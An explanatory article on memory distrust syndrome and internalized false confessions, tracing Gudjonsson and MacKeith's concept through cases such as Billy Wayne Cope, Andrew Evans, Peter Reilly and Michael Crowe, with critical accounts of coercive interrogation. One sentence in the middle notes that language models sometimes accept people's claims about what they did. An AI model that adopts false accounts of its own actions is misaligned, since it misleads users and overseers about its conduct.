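# Memory distrust syndrome and self-accusation by people who cannot recall their acts

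## False confessions and the memory behind them

A false confession is an admission of guilt by someone who did not commit the crime. Many people who make one know they are innocent and confess to end the interrogation. Others come to believe, at least for a while, that they committed the crime, although they don't remember doing it. In 1982 the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson and the psychiatrist James MacKeith named the state of mind behind such confessions "memory distrust syndrome", in which people distrust their own memories so deeply that they rely on others to tell them what happened.

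### Billy Wayne Cope

Shortly after six in the morning on November 29, 2001, Billy Wayne Cope called 911 from his home in Rock Hill, South Carolina, to report that his twelve-year-old daughter Amanda was dead in her bed. Someone had beaten, sexually assaulted and strangled her. The police found no sign of a break-in and thought Cope's manner strange. They questioned him that night from about eleven until three. He denied the crime more than 650 times, according to the legal scholar Frances Chapman (2013) in *Coerced Internalized False Confessions and Police Interrogations*. He also kept asking for a polygraph, or lie-detector test. He had taken two or three for jobs and trusted them.

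He got one the next morning, and the examiner told him he had failed. What came next is in the account by Justice Kaye Hearn, in *State v. Cope*, the South Carolina Supreme Court's 2013 opinion in the case. Cope asked whether he could have done it in his sleep. The examiner answered that he did not think that was possible. Cope then said that he "must have done it", gave a detailed confession, and signed a statement ending with the remark that these were the images that came into his mind. (At trial a psychologist for the defense, Charles Honts, rescored the test and testified that Cope had been truthful.)

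Cope later told the jury that he had trusted the machine and begun to doubt everything he had been saying, "but I had no memory of that ever happening." For some hours he believed he had killed her, and it was a relief to say so. By the next morning he thought it couldn't be right, but he confessed twice more. In one confession he said he had attacked his daughter while dreaming of an old girlfriend, a story he said he made up hoping the police would think he was crazy. By the last confession, he testified, he no longer cared what happened to him and would have signed anything.

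Laboratory tests then showed that the semen on Amanda's clothes and the saliva in a bite mark came from James Sanders, a convicted sex offender who had recently moved to the neighborhood. Prosecutors continued the case against Cope, charged both men with conspiracy, and told the jury that Cope had served up his daughter to Sanders. Liptak (2014) pointed out in the *New York Times* article *In Appeal, Scrutiny on Not One but 3 Confessions* that none of the confessions mentioned an accomplice and no evidence showed that the men knew each other. The trial judge did not let the jury hear that Sanders had committed or attempted four more sexual assaults nearby in the following six weeks, each time alone and without a sign of forced entry.

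The jury convicted both men. The state supreme court upheld Cope's conviction by three votes to two, and the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Billy Wayne Cope, Petitioner v. South Carolina* (2014), declined to hear his appeal. He died in prison in 2017, aged 53. The prosecutor, Kevin Brackett, had not changed his mind. AP's *Man serving life for killing daughter in disputed case dies* gives the prosecution's reasons: somebody must have let Sanders into the locked house, a stranger could not have found his way through the filth inside in the dark, and there was evidence that Cope had abused the girl before. The defense answered that a credit card would open the front door, and its pathologist found no evidence of earlier abuse. No court ever held Cope's confessions false, but the DNA, the missing accomplice and the contradictions between versions make it likely that they were.

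### How a confession turns out to be false

It is hard to prove that a confession is false. Steven Drizin and Richard Leo collected 125 proven false confessions from the United States between 1971 and 2002. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field by seven specialists, lists the four kinds of proof that Drizin and Leo found. The first is that no crime took place. In 1819, for example, a Vermont court sentenced the brothers Stephen and Jesse Boorn to death for killing their brother-in-law, based on their confessions, and Stephen was waiting to hang when the supposed victim was found alive in another state. The second is that the confessor was demonstrably somewhere else and could not have committed the crime. The third is that the police catch the real perpetrator, who has no connection with the confessor and knows things about the crime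 that the public does not. The fourth is that a forensic test, usually of DNA, rules the confessor out.

Cope's case nearly met two of these standards, but the conspiracy charge kept it from meeting either. If two men acted together, as prosecutors alleged, then the real perpetrator was connected to Cope, and DNA from one attacker did not rule out a second.

The National Registry of Exonerations, an American database, lists more than 3,600 people cleared since 1989. Of these, 13% had confessed, and the share is 23% in homicide cases. Among people cleared by DNA, the Innocence Project's figure is nearly 30%, though that includes cases where a co-defendant's confession contributed to the conviction. Kassin and colleagues stress that these counts leave out many false confessions, the ones made by suspects whom the police released before trial, people who pleaded guilty to lesser charges, and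 prisoners whose confessions have not been disproved.

Gudjonsson (2021), in *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions*, also reports surveys in which about a fifth of Icelandic prisoners said they had at some time confessed falsely, as did 13.8% of 2,726 pupils whom police had questioned in seven European countries. Prisoners may have their own reasons for calling an old confession false, so these figures probably deserve less weight than the exonerations. Neither the survey figures nor the exoneration figures separate people who believed their confessions from those who did not.

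### Three types

That separation goes back to *Untrue Confessions* by the Harvard psychologist Hugo Münsterberg (1908), who had a particular case in mind. In January 1906 a young carpenter in Chicago went to tend his father's horse and found a murdered woman in the barnyard. At the police station, officers immediately told him he was guilty. He denied it, then suddenly confessed, and repeated his confession with more detail each time. Friends gave him an alibi. Münsterberg, who knew the case only from documents, wrote to a Chicago doctor that the confessions must be untrue. The letter reached the newspapers, which were furious with him, and the state hanged the carpenter.

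Six days before the hanging, the young man said that he was innocent and could not remember confessing. He supposed he "must have made those statements, since they all say I did." He still denied the murder but accepted, on other people's word alone, that he had confessed to it a few months earlier.

Münsterberg's explanation was that the flash of a revolver had thrown the man into something like a hypnotic trance. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of one remark in a newspaper and a likeness to a couple of patients. His classification of motives for confessing has lasted much better. Some people confess to shield someone else. Others confess from hope or fear, and he included the Boorn brothers in this group because they seem to have calculated that confessing might reduce the charge from murder to manslaughter. Still others confess "with real conviction", worn down by emotion, exhaustion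 or the authority of their questioners. He thought this had happened to a few of the accused at the Salem witch trials of 1692, whose examiners kept them standing and sleepless for hours. He also thought these kinds of confession shaded into one another, with no sharp line between calculation and belief.

In 1985 Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman turned an earlier sketch into the classification of false confessions researchers still use. They drew on an old distinction in social psychology between going along with a group to stay out of trouble and going along because one takes what it says as information about the world.

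A voluntary false confession is one made without pressure from the police. About 200 people, for example, confessed to the 1932 kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby son. Motives include fame and self-punishment, but the most common may be protecting the real culprit. In one study, 17% of young detainees said they had confessed falsely, and about half of those said they did it to protect somebody.

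In a compliant false confession, a person who knows he is innocent confesses to escape the pressure or to gain something, which can be as small as sleep, a phone call or going home. The five teenagers who confessed in the Central Park jogger case of 1989 took their confessions back immediately. Juries still convicted them, and it took thirteen years to clear them.

An internalized false confession is made by an innocent person who has come to believe that he committed the crime, or may have. Richard Ofshe and Richard Leo have argued that these confessions should be called "persuaded" instead, because the belief is often uncertain and short-lived.

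The types are more useful for classifying confessions than for classifying people. If Cope's testimony is right, his first confession was internalized and the ones he made only a few days later were compliant.

### Belief, memory and suggestion

Cope could believe he had killed his daughter while having no memory of it. Psychologists call the conviction that something happened to oneself, with or without a memory of it, an autobiographical belief. In *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a first birthday, which almost everybody is sure they had and nobody can remember. A memory can also last after the belief has gone. The psychologist Jean Piaget vividly remembered his nurse fighting off a man who tried to kidnap him when he was a small child, but the nurse had invented the story. According to *Unringing the bell*,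 a paper on how to undo false memories, Piaget could still picture the scene long after he had stopped believing it.

It is hard to tell whether a person remembers an act or only believes they did it. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a review of false-memory experiments, describes a study by Smeets and colleagues in which two-thirds of participants appeared to remember film of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, although no such film exists. When the researchers asked more carefully, they found that 80% of those answers expressed a belief about the footage without any recollection of it. Similarly, a detective who hears "I did it" and asks nothing further doesn't know whether the suspect remembers the act.

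Cope did have images, however, and images feel much like memories. Source monitoring is the process of deciding whether a mental picture comes from experience, imagination or something one has heard. It fails, for example, when someone can't tell whether they locked the front door or only thought about locking it. Cope's questioners had told him that night how his daughter died, and he testified that he formed his images from what they told him. He may even have kept some track of their source, since the word in his signed statement is "images".

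In confabulation, a person fills a gap in memory with invented material and sincerely believes it. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on the everyday forms of confabulation, opens with Henry, who has damage to the frontal part of his brain. He has been married for thirty years but says it has been four months. When someone asks how he can then have four children, he explains that he adopted them. Specialists call this provoked confabulation because it answers a direct question, and an interrogation consists almost entirely of direct questions. In spontaneous confabulation, nobody has to ask; a patient might get dressed for a job he left twenty years ago. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* links the spontaneous form to frontal-lobe disease and describes one theory of the provoked form, that people are trying to retrieve an answer their memory doesn't contain. Healthy people do this too, according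 to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*. A friend asked what he had for lunch three Tuesdays ago may say soup, because he usually has soup, and believe it.

People also differ in interrogative suggestibility, the tendency to accept leading questions and to change one's answers under pressure. Some witnesses who are asked the color of a getaway car that never existed will say blue, and some of those will switch to green if the questioner frowns. Gudjonsson developed the standard tests of this tendency, and one of his cases shows that a score depends partly on who is asking. Engin Raghip, one of three men convicted in the British "Tottenham Three" case, had an average score when an expert tested him before his trial. When Gudjonsson tested him in 1988, he was abnormally suggestible on two tests eleven days apart. Raghip turned out to have distrusted and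 disliked the first expert. Gudjonsson's research on how suspicion and anger affect suggestibility helped to win Raghip's appeal in 1991. If distrust did lower Raghip's first score, trust in the questioner makes a suspect easier to lead, and Cope told an interviewer that he had always trusted officials.

The last two terms describe the two ways a memory can be wrong. A commission error is remembering something that did not happen, as when you distinctly remember posting a letter and then find it in your bag. An omission error is failing to remember something that did happen, as when you search your bag for a letter you posted yesterday. People can worry about one and not the other, and the difference matters a great deal for a suspect. A suspect who fears commission errors has a reason to doubt any picture of the crime that comes into his head, while one who fears omission errors has a reason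 to think that having no memory of the crime does not prove his innocence.

In these terms, Cope concluded that he had made an omission error, believing he had killed someone and forgotten it. Thomas Sawyer, another case in Chapman's article, did much the same. Over sixteen hours, the police asked him to imagine how he might have killed his neighbor during an alcoholic blackout, and he ended by saying, "I guess I must have done it." Both men were stating a conclusion rather than reporting a memory.

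It is strange for someone with no memory of a crime to conclude that they committed it. If a friend insists that you punched somebody at a party last night, and you were sober and remember no punch, you will normally decide that the friend is wrong. A killing should be even harder to forget. Fear and exhaustion may explain why a suspect says he did it, but they don't obviously explain why he believes it. Mental illness and low intelligence don't explain every case either. Cope had college degrees in electronics and computer engineering and, according to Chapman, no documented history of mental disorder, although his lawyers later spoke of mental problems.

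Researchers now ask much the same question about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model has no memory of its training or past conversations, and it sometimes accepts people's claims about what it did.

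## What memory distrust syndrome is

In the summer of 1975, Gudjonsson was working as a detective in Reykjavík when a young woman reported her purse stolen. She suspected a man, called David in *The Psychology of False Confessions* (Gudjonsson, 2018), whom she had met at a club the night before and taken home for more drinks. David remembered going to the flat but little of what happened there. He soon agreed that he must have taken the purse, though he couldn't say what had become of it, and he apologized and wanted to settle the matter quickly. The woman later found the purse with everything still in it. David was prone to blackouts after heavy drinking and had learned from them not to trust his memory.

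### Two definitions

A few years later, in London, Gudjonsson met MacKeith, who knew of a couple of similar cases at English police stations. They presented their findings at a conference in Stockholm in 1981 and published their paper the next year. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to ...* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni, 2026) reports that the 1982 paper used the name memory distrust syndrome for people who could be talked into thinking they might be guilty of a crime, because earlier problems with their memory had left them unable to trust it.

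That describes David almost perfectly, but it doesn't fit Billy Wayne Cope, who began to doubt himself when an examiner told him he had failed a polygraph. As far as anyone has reported, Cope's doubts had nothing to do with earlier memory problems.

By 2003 Gudjonsson had evaluated many more suspects, and he redefined the syndrome as "a condition where people develop profound distrust of their memory recollections", which leaves them "particularly susceptible to relying on external cues and suggestions". The definition no longer requires an earlier memory impairment, so the distrust can begin in the interrogation room, as Cope's did. It also no longer refers to a crime, so it can include witnesses and, in principle, anybody who relies on other people for an account of his own past. However, the distrust now has to be profound. Gudjonsson and his co-authors explain in the 2026 paper that mild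 distrust is common and often harmless, and that the syndrome begins where distrust damages a person's ability to give reliable statements under interrogation.

Neither definition requires the person to be innocent. Suppose a man did hit someone during a blackout, and believes the police when they tell him so. He fits both definitions just as well as David does, and he reasoned in the same way.

### With a memory and without one

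Gudjonsson has seen the syndrome arise in two situations. Some suspects have no memory of the relevant time, because of amnesia or drink. Others clearly remember that they didn't commit the crime, until the questioning makes them doubt it. Examples are Peter Reilly and Michael Crowe, two American teenagers whose interrogators led them to believe they had killed a close relative.

A suspect who remembers spending the evening at home has to give up more than David, who only had to add a theft to a night that was mostly blank. The suspect has to stop believing a memory he still has, as Piaget did with his memory of the kidnapper, although Piaget was right to stop. In *Who doesn't believe their memories?*, Nash, Saraiva and Hope use the term "nonbelieved memories" for recollections that stay vivid after the person stops believing them.

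In practice one situation can turn into the other, when a suspect who at first remembers that he is innocent comes to suppose that there is a gap in his memory. Cope at first kept denying the crime, so he evidently didn't think he might have forgotten something. Once he believed the polygraph, he had to find a period he couldn't vouch for, and he suggested the time he was asleep.

Researchers disagree about which kind of memory error is involved. Nash and colleagues point out that in most of Gudjonsson's cases the suspects believed they had made an omission error, often because they drank or took drugs so heavily that forgetting a crime seemed plausible. According to Gudjonsson and colleagues, commission errors are characteristic of both situations, and omission errors play at most a supporting part. Much of the disagreement seems to be about what to count. Nash and colleagues look at what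 the suspect fears about his memory, while Gudjonsson and colleagues look at what he then gets wrong, and they count accepting false information as a commission error even if he never comes to remember it. David's case fits both descriptions, because he feared that he had forgotten a theft and so accepted that he had committed one that never took place. Nash and colleagues' method would class this as an omission error, and Gudjonsson and colleagues' method would class it as a commission error.

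### Andrew Evans

A murder case from the 1970s seems at first to be a clear example of a suspect with no memory. Gudjonsson, MacKeith and the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman described it in *Unreliable admissions to homicide* (1999), a paper in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. They call the man only "the appellant" in their summary, but he is Andrew Evans. Like Evans, the appellant spent 25 years in prison before judges quashed his conviction. Gudjonsson also lists Evans among the people he evaluated, and cites Evans's appeal as one in which a court accepted memory distrust syndrome.

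Evans was a 17-year-old soldier when someone battered 14-year-old Judith Roberts to death in Staffordshire in 1972. According to *Andrew Evans*, an entry in the Evidence-Based Justice Lab's database of miscarriages of justice at the University of Exeter, he went to the police himself because he had seen the victim's face in a dream. He signed a confession, then went through several "abreaction" interviews, in which a doctor gives a drug, usually a sedative, in the hope of releasing buried memories. According to the database, the investigators used this "truth drug" on him. Gudjonsson and his two co-authors concluded that the interviews confused Evans further and also confused the court, which convicted him in 1973.

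The Court of Appeal allowed Evans's appeal on December 3, 1997. He had been in prison since Edward Heath was prime minister, as Michael Streeter noted in the *Independent*, and no one wrongly convicted was thought to have served longer. The summary of the judgment in the Inner Temple Library's *Miscarriages of Justice* (2017) gives several reasons for the decision. The police had not cautioned Evans when they should have, had not offered him a solicitor, and had not called a doctor when he first appeared, although he urgently needed one. The judges found the confession unreliable, and no scientific evidence linked him to the crime. *Unreliable admissions to homicide* credits the fresh psychological and psychiatric evidence for the successful appeal. Both accounts may well be right, but they make it hard to say how much the syndrome itself contributed to his release.

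Evans's case fits the "no memory" description less well than it seems to. An innocent man doesn't remember the murder because he has nothing to remember. A doctor who diagnoses him with amnesia for the offense has already assumed that he committed it, and the diagnosis may then affect him as the polygraph affected Cope, by giving him an expert's word that he has memories he can't reach. Gudjonsson, Kopelman and MacKeith thought the diagnosis was a mistake. They advised the court that Evans had a form of source amnesia, meaning that he had something in his head about the crime but had lost track of where he got it. The Inner Temple Library's account mentions television coverage and conversations with police officers as possible sources, but adds that nobody had looked into this closely.

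So Evans's case is poor evidence that amnesia produces false confessions, but better evidence that a person can come to distrust an intact memory if he, or somebody he trusts, thinks he has lost some of it.

### Carole Richardson

Carole Richardson was one of the Guildford Four, whom an English court wrongly convicted of the IRA's 1974 pub bombings in Guildford and who went free in 1989. She really had forgotten where she had been, so she couldn't give the police an alibi after her arrest. According to Gudjonsson and colleagues, her memory had faded, the arrest had confused her and she didn't have her diary. The police were suspicious because she couldn't remember.

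Few people could say without a diary what they did on an ordinary evening two months ago. Richardson's lapse was an omission error, and it misled the police. She didn't have to doubt what she did remember or take a detective's word for the rest, so on this evidence alone she did not have the syndrome. Gudjonsson and colleagues treat such forgetting as a possible contributing factor. That seems fair, since a suspect who can't account for an evening can't easily rule out what others say she did that evening.

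### Conditions that resemble it

Everyone distrusts their memory now and then. Nash and colleagues write that memory researchers often hear friends and strangers complain about their own poor memories. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often distrust their memory more. A man who doesn't trust his memory of checking the stove checks it again, and because the checks are so alike, his memory of each becomes less distinct. He doesn't have memory distrust syndrome, because he doesn't depend on anyone else to tell him what he did. But the 2003 definition, read literally, might include him, since his distrust can be profound and the stove is an external cue.

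Peter Hain, an anti-apartheid activist who later became a British cabinet minister, came closer. In October 1975 the police accused him of snatching a bundle of five-pound notes from a bank cashier in London. They held him for eleven hours and left him alone in a cell after questioning him. "I began to wonder whether perhaps I had done it," he wrote later. For a moment he thought he might have "flipped". But then he asked himself what he had done with the money. A jury acquitted him in 1976. Gudjonsson uses the episode to show how isolation and an accusing interrogator can make a confident man doubt his memory. Hain stopped short of the syndrome because he checked the accusation against something besides his memory and found that it didn't fit. When David couldn't say where the purse was, he assumed he had forgotten that too.

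Amnesia is a loss of memory, whereas distrust is an opinion about one's memory, and people can have either without the other. Henry, the patient who thought he had been married for four months, had lost his memory of most of thirty years but answered with complete assurance. Source amnesia need not bother anyone either, since most people know that Paris is the capital of France without remembering who told them. It becomes dangerous when a person knows a murder victim's face, cannot remember how, and concludes that he must have seen it at the time of the murder.

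People with implanted false memories trust their memory too much. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* opens with Sheri Storm, who after months of therapy remembered her father sexually abusing her and forcing her to take part in satanic rituals. Other patients of the same therapist turned out to remember similar things, and Storm eventually realized that the abuse had never happened. She had believed her vivid memories, whereas David believed he had taken a purse even though he had no memory of taking it. Distrusting one's memory can still lead to a false memory, because imagining an event makes people more confident that it happened, and a suspect who thinks he has forgotten a crime has a reason to try imagining it. Thomas Sawyer did this when the police asked him to.

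Compliance is the hardest to tell apart from the syndrome, because the suspect may say the same words in either case. A suspect who is only complying doesn't believe his confession, as Cope says he didn't believe his last one. Gudjonsson has learned to treat phrases like "maybe I did do it" as a warning sign that a suspect has been inferring his own guilt, since someone who confesses only to get some sleep has less need to hedge. But that person might also hedge to avoid lying outright, so an investigator would do better to ask whether the suspect remembers the act or has only concluded that he did it.

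### Traits and states

Psychologists call a lasting feature of a person a trait and a passing condition a state. David's distrust of his memory was close to a trait, since he already had it when he arrived at the police station. Hain's was a state that began in custody, and he had no history of blackouts to contribute to it.

Most interrogations that end in the syndrome probably involve both. Detectives questioned Stephen Miller, one of three men wrongly convicted of a murder in Cardiff, for almost thirteen hours and rejected his account more than 300 times. At first he angrily denied everything. Then, as Gudjonsson describes it, he began to accept that he had been "stoned" around the time of the murder, that drugs affected his memory, and that he might have been there. The detectives' pressure had turned his own drug use into a reason to doubt himself.

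The largest group of cases comes from Iceland, where courts convicted six young people over the disappearance of two men in 1974. The case had no bodies or forensic evidence, only confessions that contradicted one another. In *The Role of Memory Distrust in Cases of Internalised False Confession*, Gudjonsson and four co-authors found profound memory distrust about the alleged crimes in five of the six. They attributed it to coercive questioning, long solitary confinement, information that leaked into the suspects' accounts, a lack of support during interviews, and the suspects' own lasting and temporary weaknesses.

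The pressure varied widely. Kristján Vidarsson spent 682 days in solitary confinement and at least 215 hours under questioning, while Albert Skaftason spent 88 days and 17 hours. Gudjonsson diagnoses the syndrome in both. One of the six did not develop it, although even the shortest confinement lasted almost three months. Six people are too few to separate the effect of temperament from that of treatment, but their cases suggest that pressure alone doesn't determine who stops trusting their memory. The state can also persist after the pressure stops. Some forty years later, Gudjonsson reported that one of the men had never recovered his trust in his memory, and that this still spoiled his life.

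### Whether it is a syndrome

In medicine, a syndrome is a set of signs and symptoms that regularly occur together, whether or not the cause is known. Memory distrust syndrome has two main features, and in Gudjonsson's definition the first, distrust of memory, leads to the second, reliance on others. There is no agreed threshold for when the distrust is "profound", and the syndrome has no established course. It is not listed as a disorder in either of the main diagnostic manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Gudjonsson writes that he and MacKeith meant the term as a "general description", and that the courts in the Evans case and in a Norwegian murder case accepted it as a descriptive concept.

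The medical name may still have been useful in court. After a 1975 judgment, *Regina v. Turner*, English judges generally wanted evidence of mental illness before they would hear a psychologist or psychiatrist, reasoning that jurors already know how ordinary people behave under stress. A syndrome probably sounded more like a matter for experts than "the suspect got confused" did. There is no sign that Gudjonsson and MacKeith chose the word for that reason, but the evidence for the syndrome comes largely from cases in which they and their colleagues were expert witnesses. The three experts who wrote the Evans paper had all given their opinion at his appeal. The people who describe the syndrome have therefore often been the ones arguing that a particular suspect had it, though that doesn't make them wrong about Evans.

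A bigger drawback is that "syndrome" suggests something wrong with the suspect. That fits David, whose blackouts had made him distrust his memory before any detective spoke to him, but it fits Reilly and Crowe much less well because they trusted their memories until the police questioned them.

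## Peter Reilly and Michael Crowe

Peter Reilly was 18 when he told Connecticut police that he had killed his mother, and Michael Crowe was 14 when he told California police that he had killed his sister. Both had firmly denied it at first. Police recorded both interrogations, so accounts of how each came to accuse himself need not rely only on what he remembered later.

### Reilly's confession

Reilly spent the evening of Friday, September 28, 1973, at a teen center meeting in a church. He drove a friend home, then returned to his house in Canaan and found his mother, Barbara Gibbons, on her bedroom floor, covered in blood and barely breathing. He phoned an acquaintance who had an ambulance, then a doctor's house, then the hospital. A state trooper arrived at 10:02 and could not find a pulse. Someone had cut her throat, stabbed her repeatedly, and broken three of her ribs and both her thighbones.

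The judge who tried the case, Speziale (1976), in *Reilly v. State*, describes the hours that followed. The police searched Reilly and found no blood on his body or clothes. They took him to a barracks at about 1:45 in the morning, and a lieutenant questioned him there from six until eight. Like Cope many years later, Reilly had asked for a polygraph test, so officers drove him to Hartford for one. The test and the questioning there lasted more than six hours. (Speziale later counted the request for a polygraph among the reasons the police had for suspecting him.)

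Reilly wrote long afterward, in an opinion piece that McCutcheon quotes in the *Davis Vanguard*, that his questioners repeatedly told him he had failed the test, although he knew he hadn't lied. Writers on the case disagree about whether the examiner misread the charts or made up the result. Speziale's opinion does not give the result, and Reilly could report only what his questioners told him. The answer matters much more for judging the police than for understanding Reilly, who would have heard the same thing either way.

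Reilly lived in a small town, knew some of the officers and believed they were there to help him. He also knew that he wasn't lying. If the officers and the polygraph were right, he must have killed his mother without knowing it, as his questioners suggested. According to *Peter A. Reilly Trial*, an encyclopedia entry, he agreed that he might have killed her and blocked it out. "It really looks like I did it," he said.

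In his written confession, Reilly said he remembered slashing at his mother's throat with a razor he used for model airplanes, and jumping on her legs. Johnson's *False Confessions and Fundamental Fairness*, a law review article, quotes him as later saying that the things an interrogator suggests to you "pop up in a conversation a short time later but from your own lips." If that is right, he had lost track of which details came from the police, a failure of source monitoring. It is less clear that he ever had mental images of the killing, since a suspect may write "I remember" simply because that is how people write confessions.

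*Time* magazine reported that Reilly confessed after 25 nearly sleepless hours. The two periods of questioning that Speziale lists add up to a little over eight hours, so *Time* presumably counted most of his time in custody. Eight hours is long for a police interview, but it is about half the average of 16.3 hours that Gudjonsson gives for the proven false confessions collected by Drizin and Leo.

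### How the case against Reilly collapsed

Reilly took back his confession, and at his trial in 1974 he told the jury what he had told the first trooper. Prosecutors had the confession, some evidence that he and his mother quarreled, and witnesses who thought he hadn't grieved enough. A medical examiner testified that Reilly could have caused all the injuries without getting blood on himself. The defense called no medical expert to dispute this testimony and no psychiatrist or psychologist to explain the confession, although it had a favorable psychological report. The jurors deliberated for more than fifteen hours over two days. Speziale then urged them to give due weight to one another's opinions, and within half an hour they convicted Reilly of manslaughter. Speziale sentenced him to between six and sixteen years.

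Two years later the same judge ordered a new trial. Much of the new evidence concerned when Reilly got home and when he called for help. Marion Madow, whose husband had the ambulance, remembered which scene of the film *Kelly's Heroes* she was watching when Reilly phoned, and a CBS executive testified that the network had broadcast that scene at 9:50:10. Other witnesses said that Reilly's friend was at his own door at 9:45, and the police had found that the drive from there to Reilly's house took about five and a half minutes. Reilly had therefore arrived home only moments before he called. Prosecutors had argued at the trial that between arriving and calling he killed his mother, washed, changed and got rid of his bloody clothes.

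The judge also heard that a fingerprint on the back screen door belonged to a local man, and that a witness had withdrawn the alibi she had given the man's brother. Milton Helpern, a former chief medical examiner of New York, testified that the killer would have had blood on him. Investigators had found none on Reilly, in the house's drains or in the septic tank.

The defense called a psychiatrist, Herbert Spiegel, to explain the confession. Spiegel had given Reilly a new test of how people concentrate, and he concluded that Reilly had little sense of who he was, was easily influenced by people in authority, and could "easily accept as a fact something that he knows nothing about." Speziale was greatly impressed. Spiegel's description fits what Reilly said on the tapes, but Spiegel examined him after the interrogation had shown that he could be persuaded, and a doctor who knows that a patient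 has confessed falsely may readily see him as suggestible. The evidence about the time is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Reilly.

Speziale nevertheless found nothing improper in the way the police had obtained the confession. He had ruled it admissible at the trial, so he was partly judging his own decision. But a judge sitting as a one-man grand jury later found errors and misconduct by the police, according to Stowe (2004) in the *New York Times* report *Exonerated but in Dark*. The state never tried Reilly again, and he was officially cleared by 1977. Thirty years after the murder, he was still looking for the killer and asked to see the police files. The files the police eventually released did not identify the killer, according to The Lakeville Journal's *Barbara Gibbons and Peter Reilly*.

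Gudjonsson writes that Reilly's case gave researchers an important model for internalized false confessions, and Kassin and Wrightsman drew on it for their three types of false confession. Because the internalized type was partly a description of Reilly, his case illustrates it very well but isn't independent evidence for it. Crowe's interrogation took place thirteen years after they published their classification, so they could not have drawn on it.

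### The questioning of Michael Crowe

On the morning of January 21, 1998, in Escondido, California, twelve-year-old Stephanie Crowe was found dead in her bedroom by her grandmother. Someone had stabbed her during the night. The evening before, several neighbors had called the police about a man named Richard Tuite, who was knocking on doors and asking for a woman called Tracy. An officer looking for him saw a door close at the Crowes' house, but didn't see who closed it, and left. On the 21st, the police picked up Tuite, took his clothes and released him.

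The police were more interested in Stephanie's brother Michael. He said he had gotten up at 4:30 with a headache and gone to the kitchen for Tylenol, and that the other bedroom doors were shut. The police believed that by then his sister was lying dead in her open doorway. Michael had been feverish the day before and was finding his way by the light of his television, so he could easily have been wrong about whether her door was shut.

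The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, printed long extracts from Michael's interrogation in its 2010 opinion on the family's lawsuit, *Crowe v. Wrisley*. The court counts four interviews in three days, although some writers count three sessions. The police had taken Michael and his younger sister to a children's shelter, away from their parents. In the first two interviews he described the night, said he had cried when he saw Stephanie, and was angry at whoever had killed her.

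The questioning changed on the evening of January 22. "I feel like I'm being treated like I killed my sister, and I didn't," Michael said. Detective Christopher McDonough tested him with a computer voice stress analyzer, a device meant to detect lies from the voice, and told him the government had long kept control of it because it was so accurate. McDonough said the test had shown some deception and asked whether Michael might be "blocking out" something in his subconscious. Michael said there was nothing to confess.

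Another detective, Ralph Claytor, then told Michael that the police had found blood in his room, lifted fingerprints from the stains and now knew who had killed Stephanie. He asked what Michael had done with the knife. "I didn't do it. I swear to God," Michael answered. Claytor kept insisting, then suggested that Michael had killed her and did not remember. Michael asked if he was sure. "I'm sure about the evidence," Claytor said. "Absolutely." As Claytor left the room, Michael was sobbing. "How could I have done this?" he said. "I don't even remember if I did it."

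When McDonough came back, Michael objected, "How can I not remember doing something like that? That's not possible." He was using what psychologists call the distinctiveness heuristic, the rule that one should remember a striking event vividly, and his conclusion was correct. The court's account contains no reply from McDonough, and the interview ended soon afterward.

The last interview, the next day, took more than six hours. A clinical psychologist watched from another room and advised the police. The detectives made several false claims to Michael. They repeated that there was blood in his room and added that they had found more in the bathroom sink. They said they knew he had moved Stephanie's body. They said they had proof that no one had entered the house, although they knew that several doors and at least one window had been unlocked. At some point they also told him that his parents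 believed he was guilty.

Claytor proposed a game in which he would talk about the evidence and Michael would have to explain it without saying "I don't know." An innocent person would have no true explanation to give, and Michael recognized this. "What do you want me to do?" he asked. "Make something up? Lie to you?"

Mark Wrisley, the detective who had interviewed him first, pressed him to describe the stabbing. "All I know that I did is what you told me," Michael replied. He said they had told him that he killed her, and since Claytor had asked about a knife, "I assume it was a knife." When Wrisley asked which wounds would kill a person, Michael suggested the head, then the stomach, then the chest. Anyone could have made those guesses, and he was plainly working out the crime from the questions. Writers on the case often quote Michael's blunter remark that he wasn't sure how he had done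 it and knew only that he had, but his answer to Wrisley is more revealing because he explained where he got the idea.

Wrisley had also suggested that there were two Michaels. The good one, who helped his sister with her math, had not killed her, but the bad one might have. Michael rejected this theory several times, but it was still dangerous for him because it reconciled his memory with the supposed evidence. The good Michael could truthfully say he remembered nothing even if the bad Michael had killed her. When Claytor later asked Michael about his greatest fear, he answered, "I'm afraid that there is someone else inside of me." He added that if what they were telling him was true, there must be another person in him.

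Finally, Claytor told Michael that he would go to jail if the system had to prove he was guilty, and would get help if it didn't. Michael protested that anything he told them would be a lie and that the evidence would expose it. Wrisley asked for the story anyway. Michael warned him that it was a complete lie, then pointed out the true parts as he told it. He said he really was jealous of Stephanie, who had a lot of friends. Then he said, "Here is the part where I'll start lying," and claimed he had taken a knife into her room and stabbed her three times, though she had at least eight wounds. He couldn't tell the detectives where the knife had come from or what he did with it afterward.

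At the end of the interview he told them he knew he was guilty "because she's dead and because the evidence says that I did." He prayed that someone else had done it but thought it was too late for that. "I think I did it," he said. The police arrested him the same day.

### Joshua Treadway and Aaron Houser

The detectives then turned to two of Michael's friends, both about fifteen. At Joshua Treadway's house they found a knife that belonged to Aaron Houser. They questioned Treadway through the night for thirteen and a half hours and repeatedly refused to let him sleep. Eventually he said that Houser had given him the knife used to kill Stephanie. McDonough, who was running the voice stress test again, told Treadway that he had now passed it. The story was almost certainly false, which is reason to doubt both the test and McDonough's reading of it. Two weeks later, after about twelve more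 hours of questioning, Treadway gave a long confession that contradicted itself and facts the police already knew.

Houser never confessed. McDonough asked him to say how he would "theoretically" kill Stephanie, and supplied details through his questions, but over nine and a half hours Houser did not accept that he had taken part. He answered "I did and you said I lied" when McDonough told him to tell the truth.

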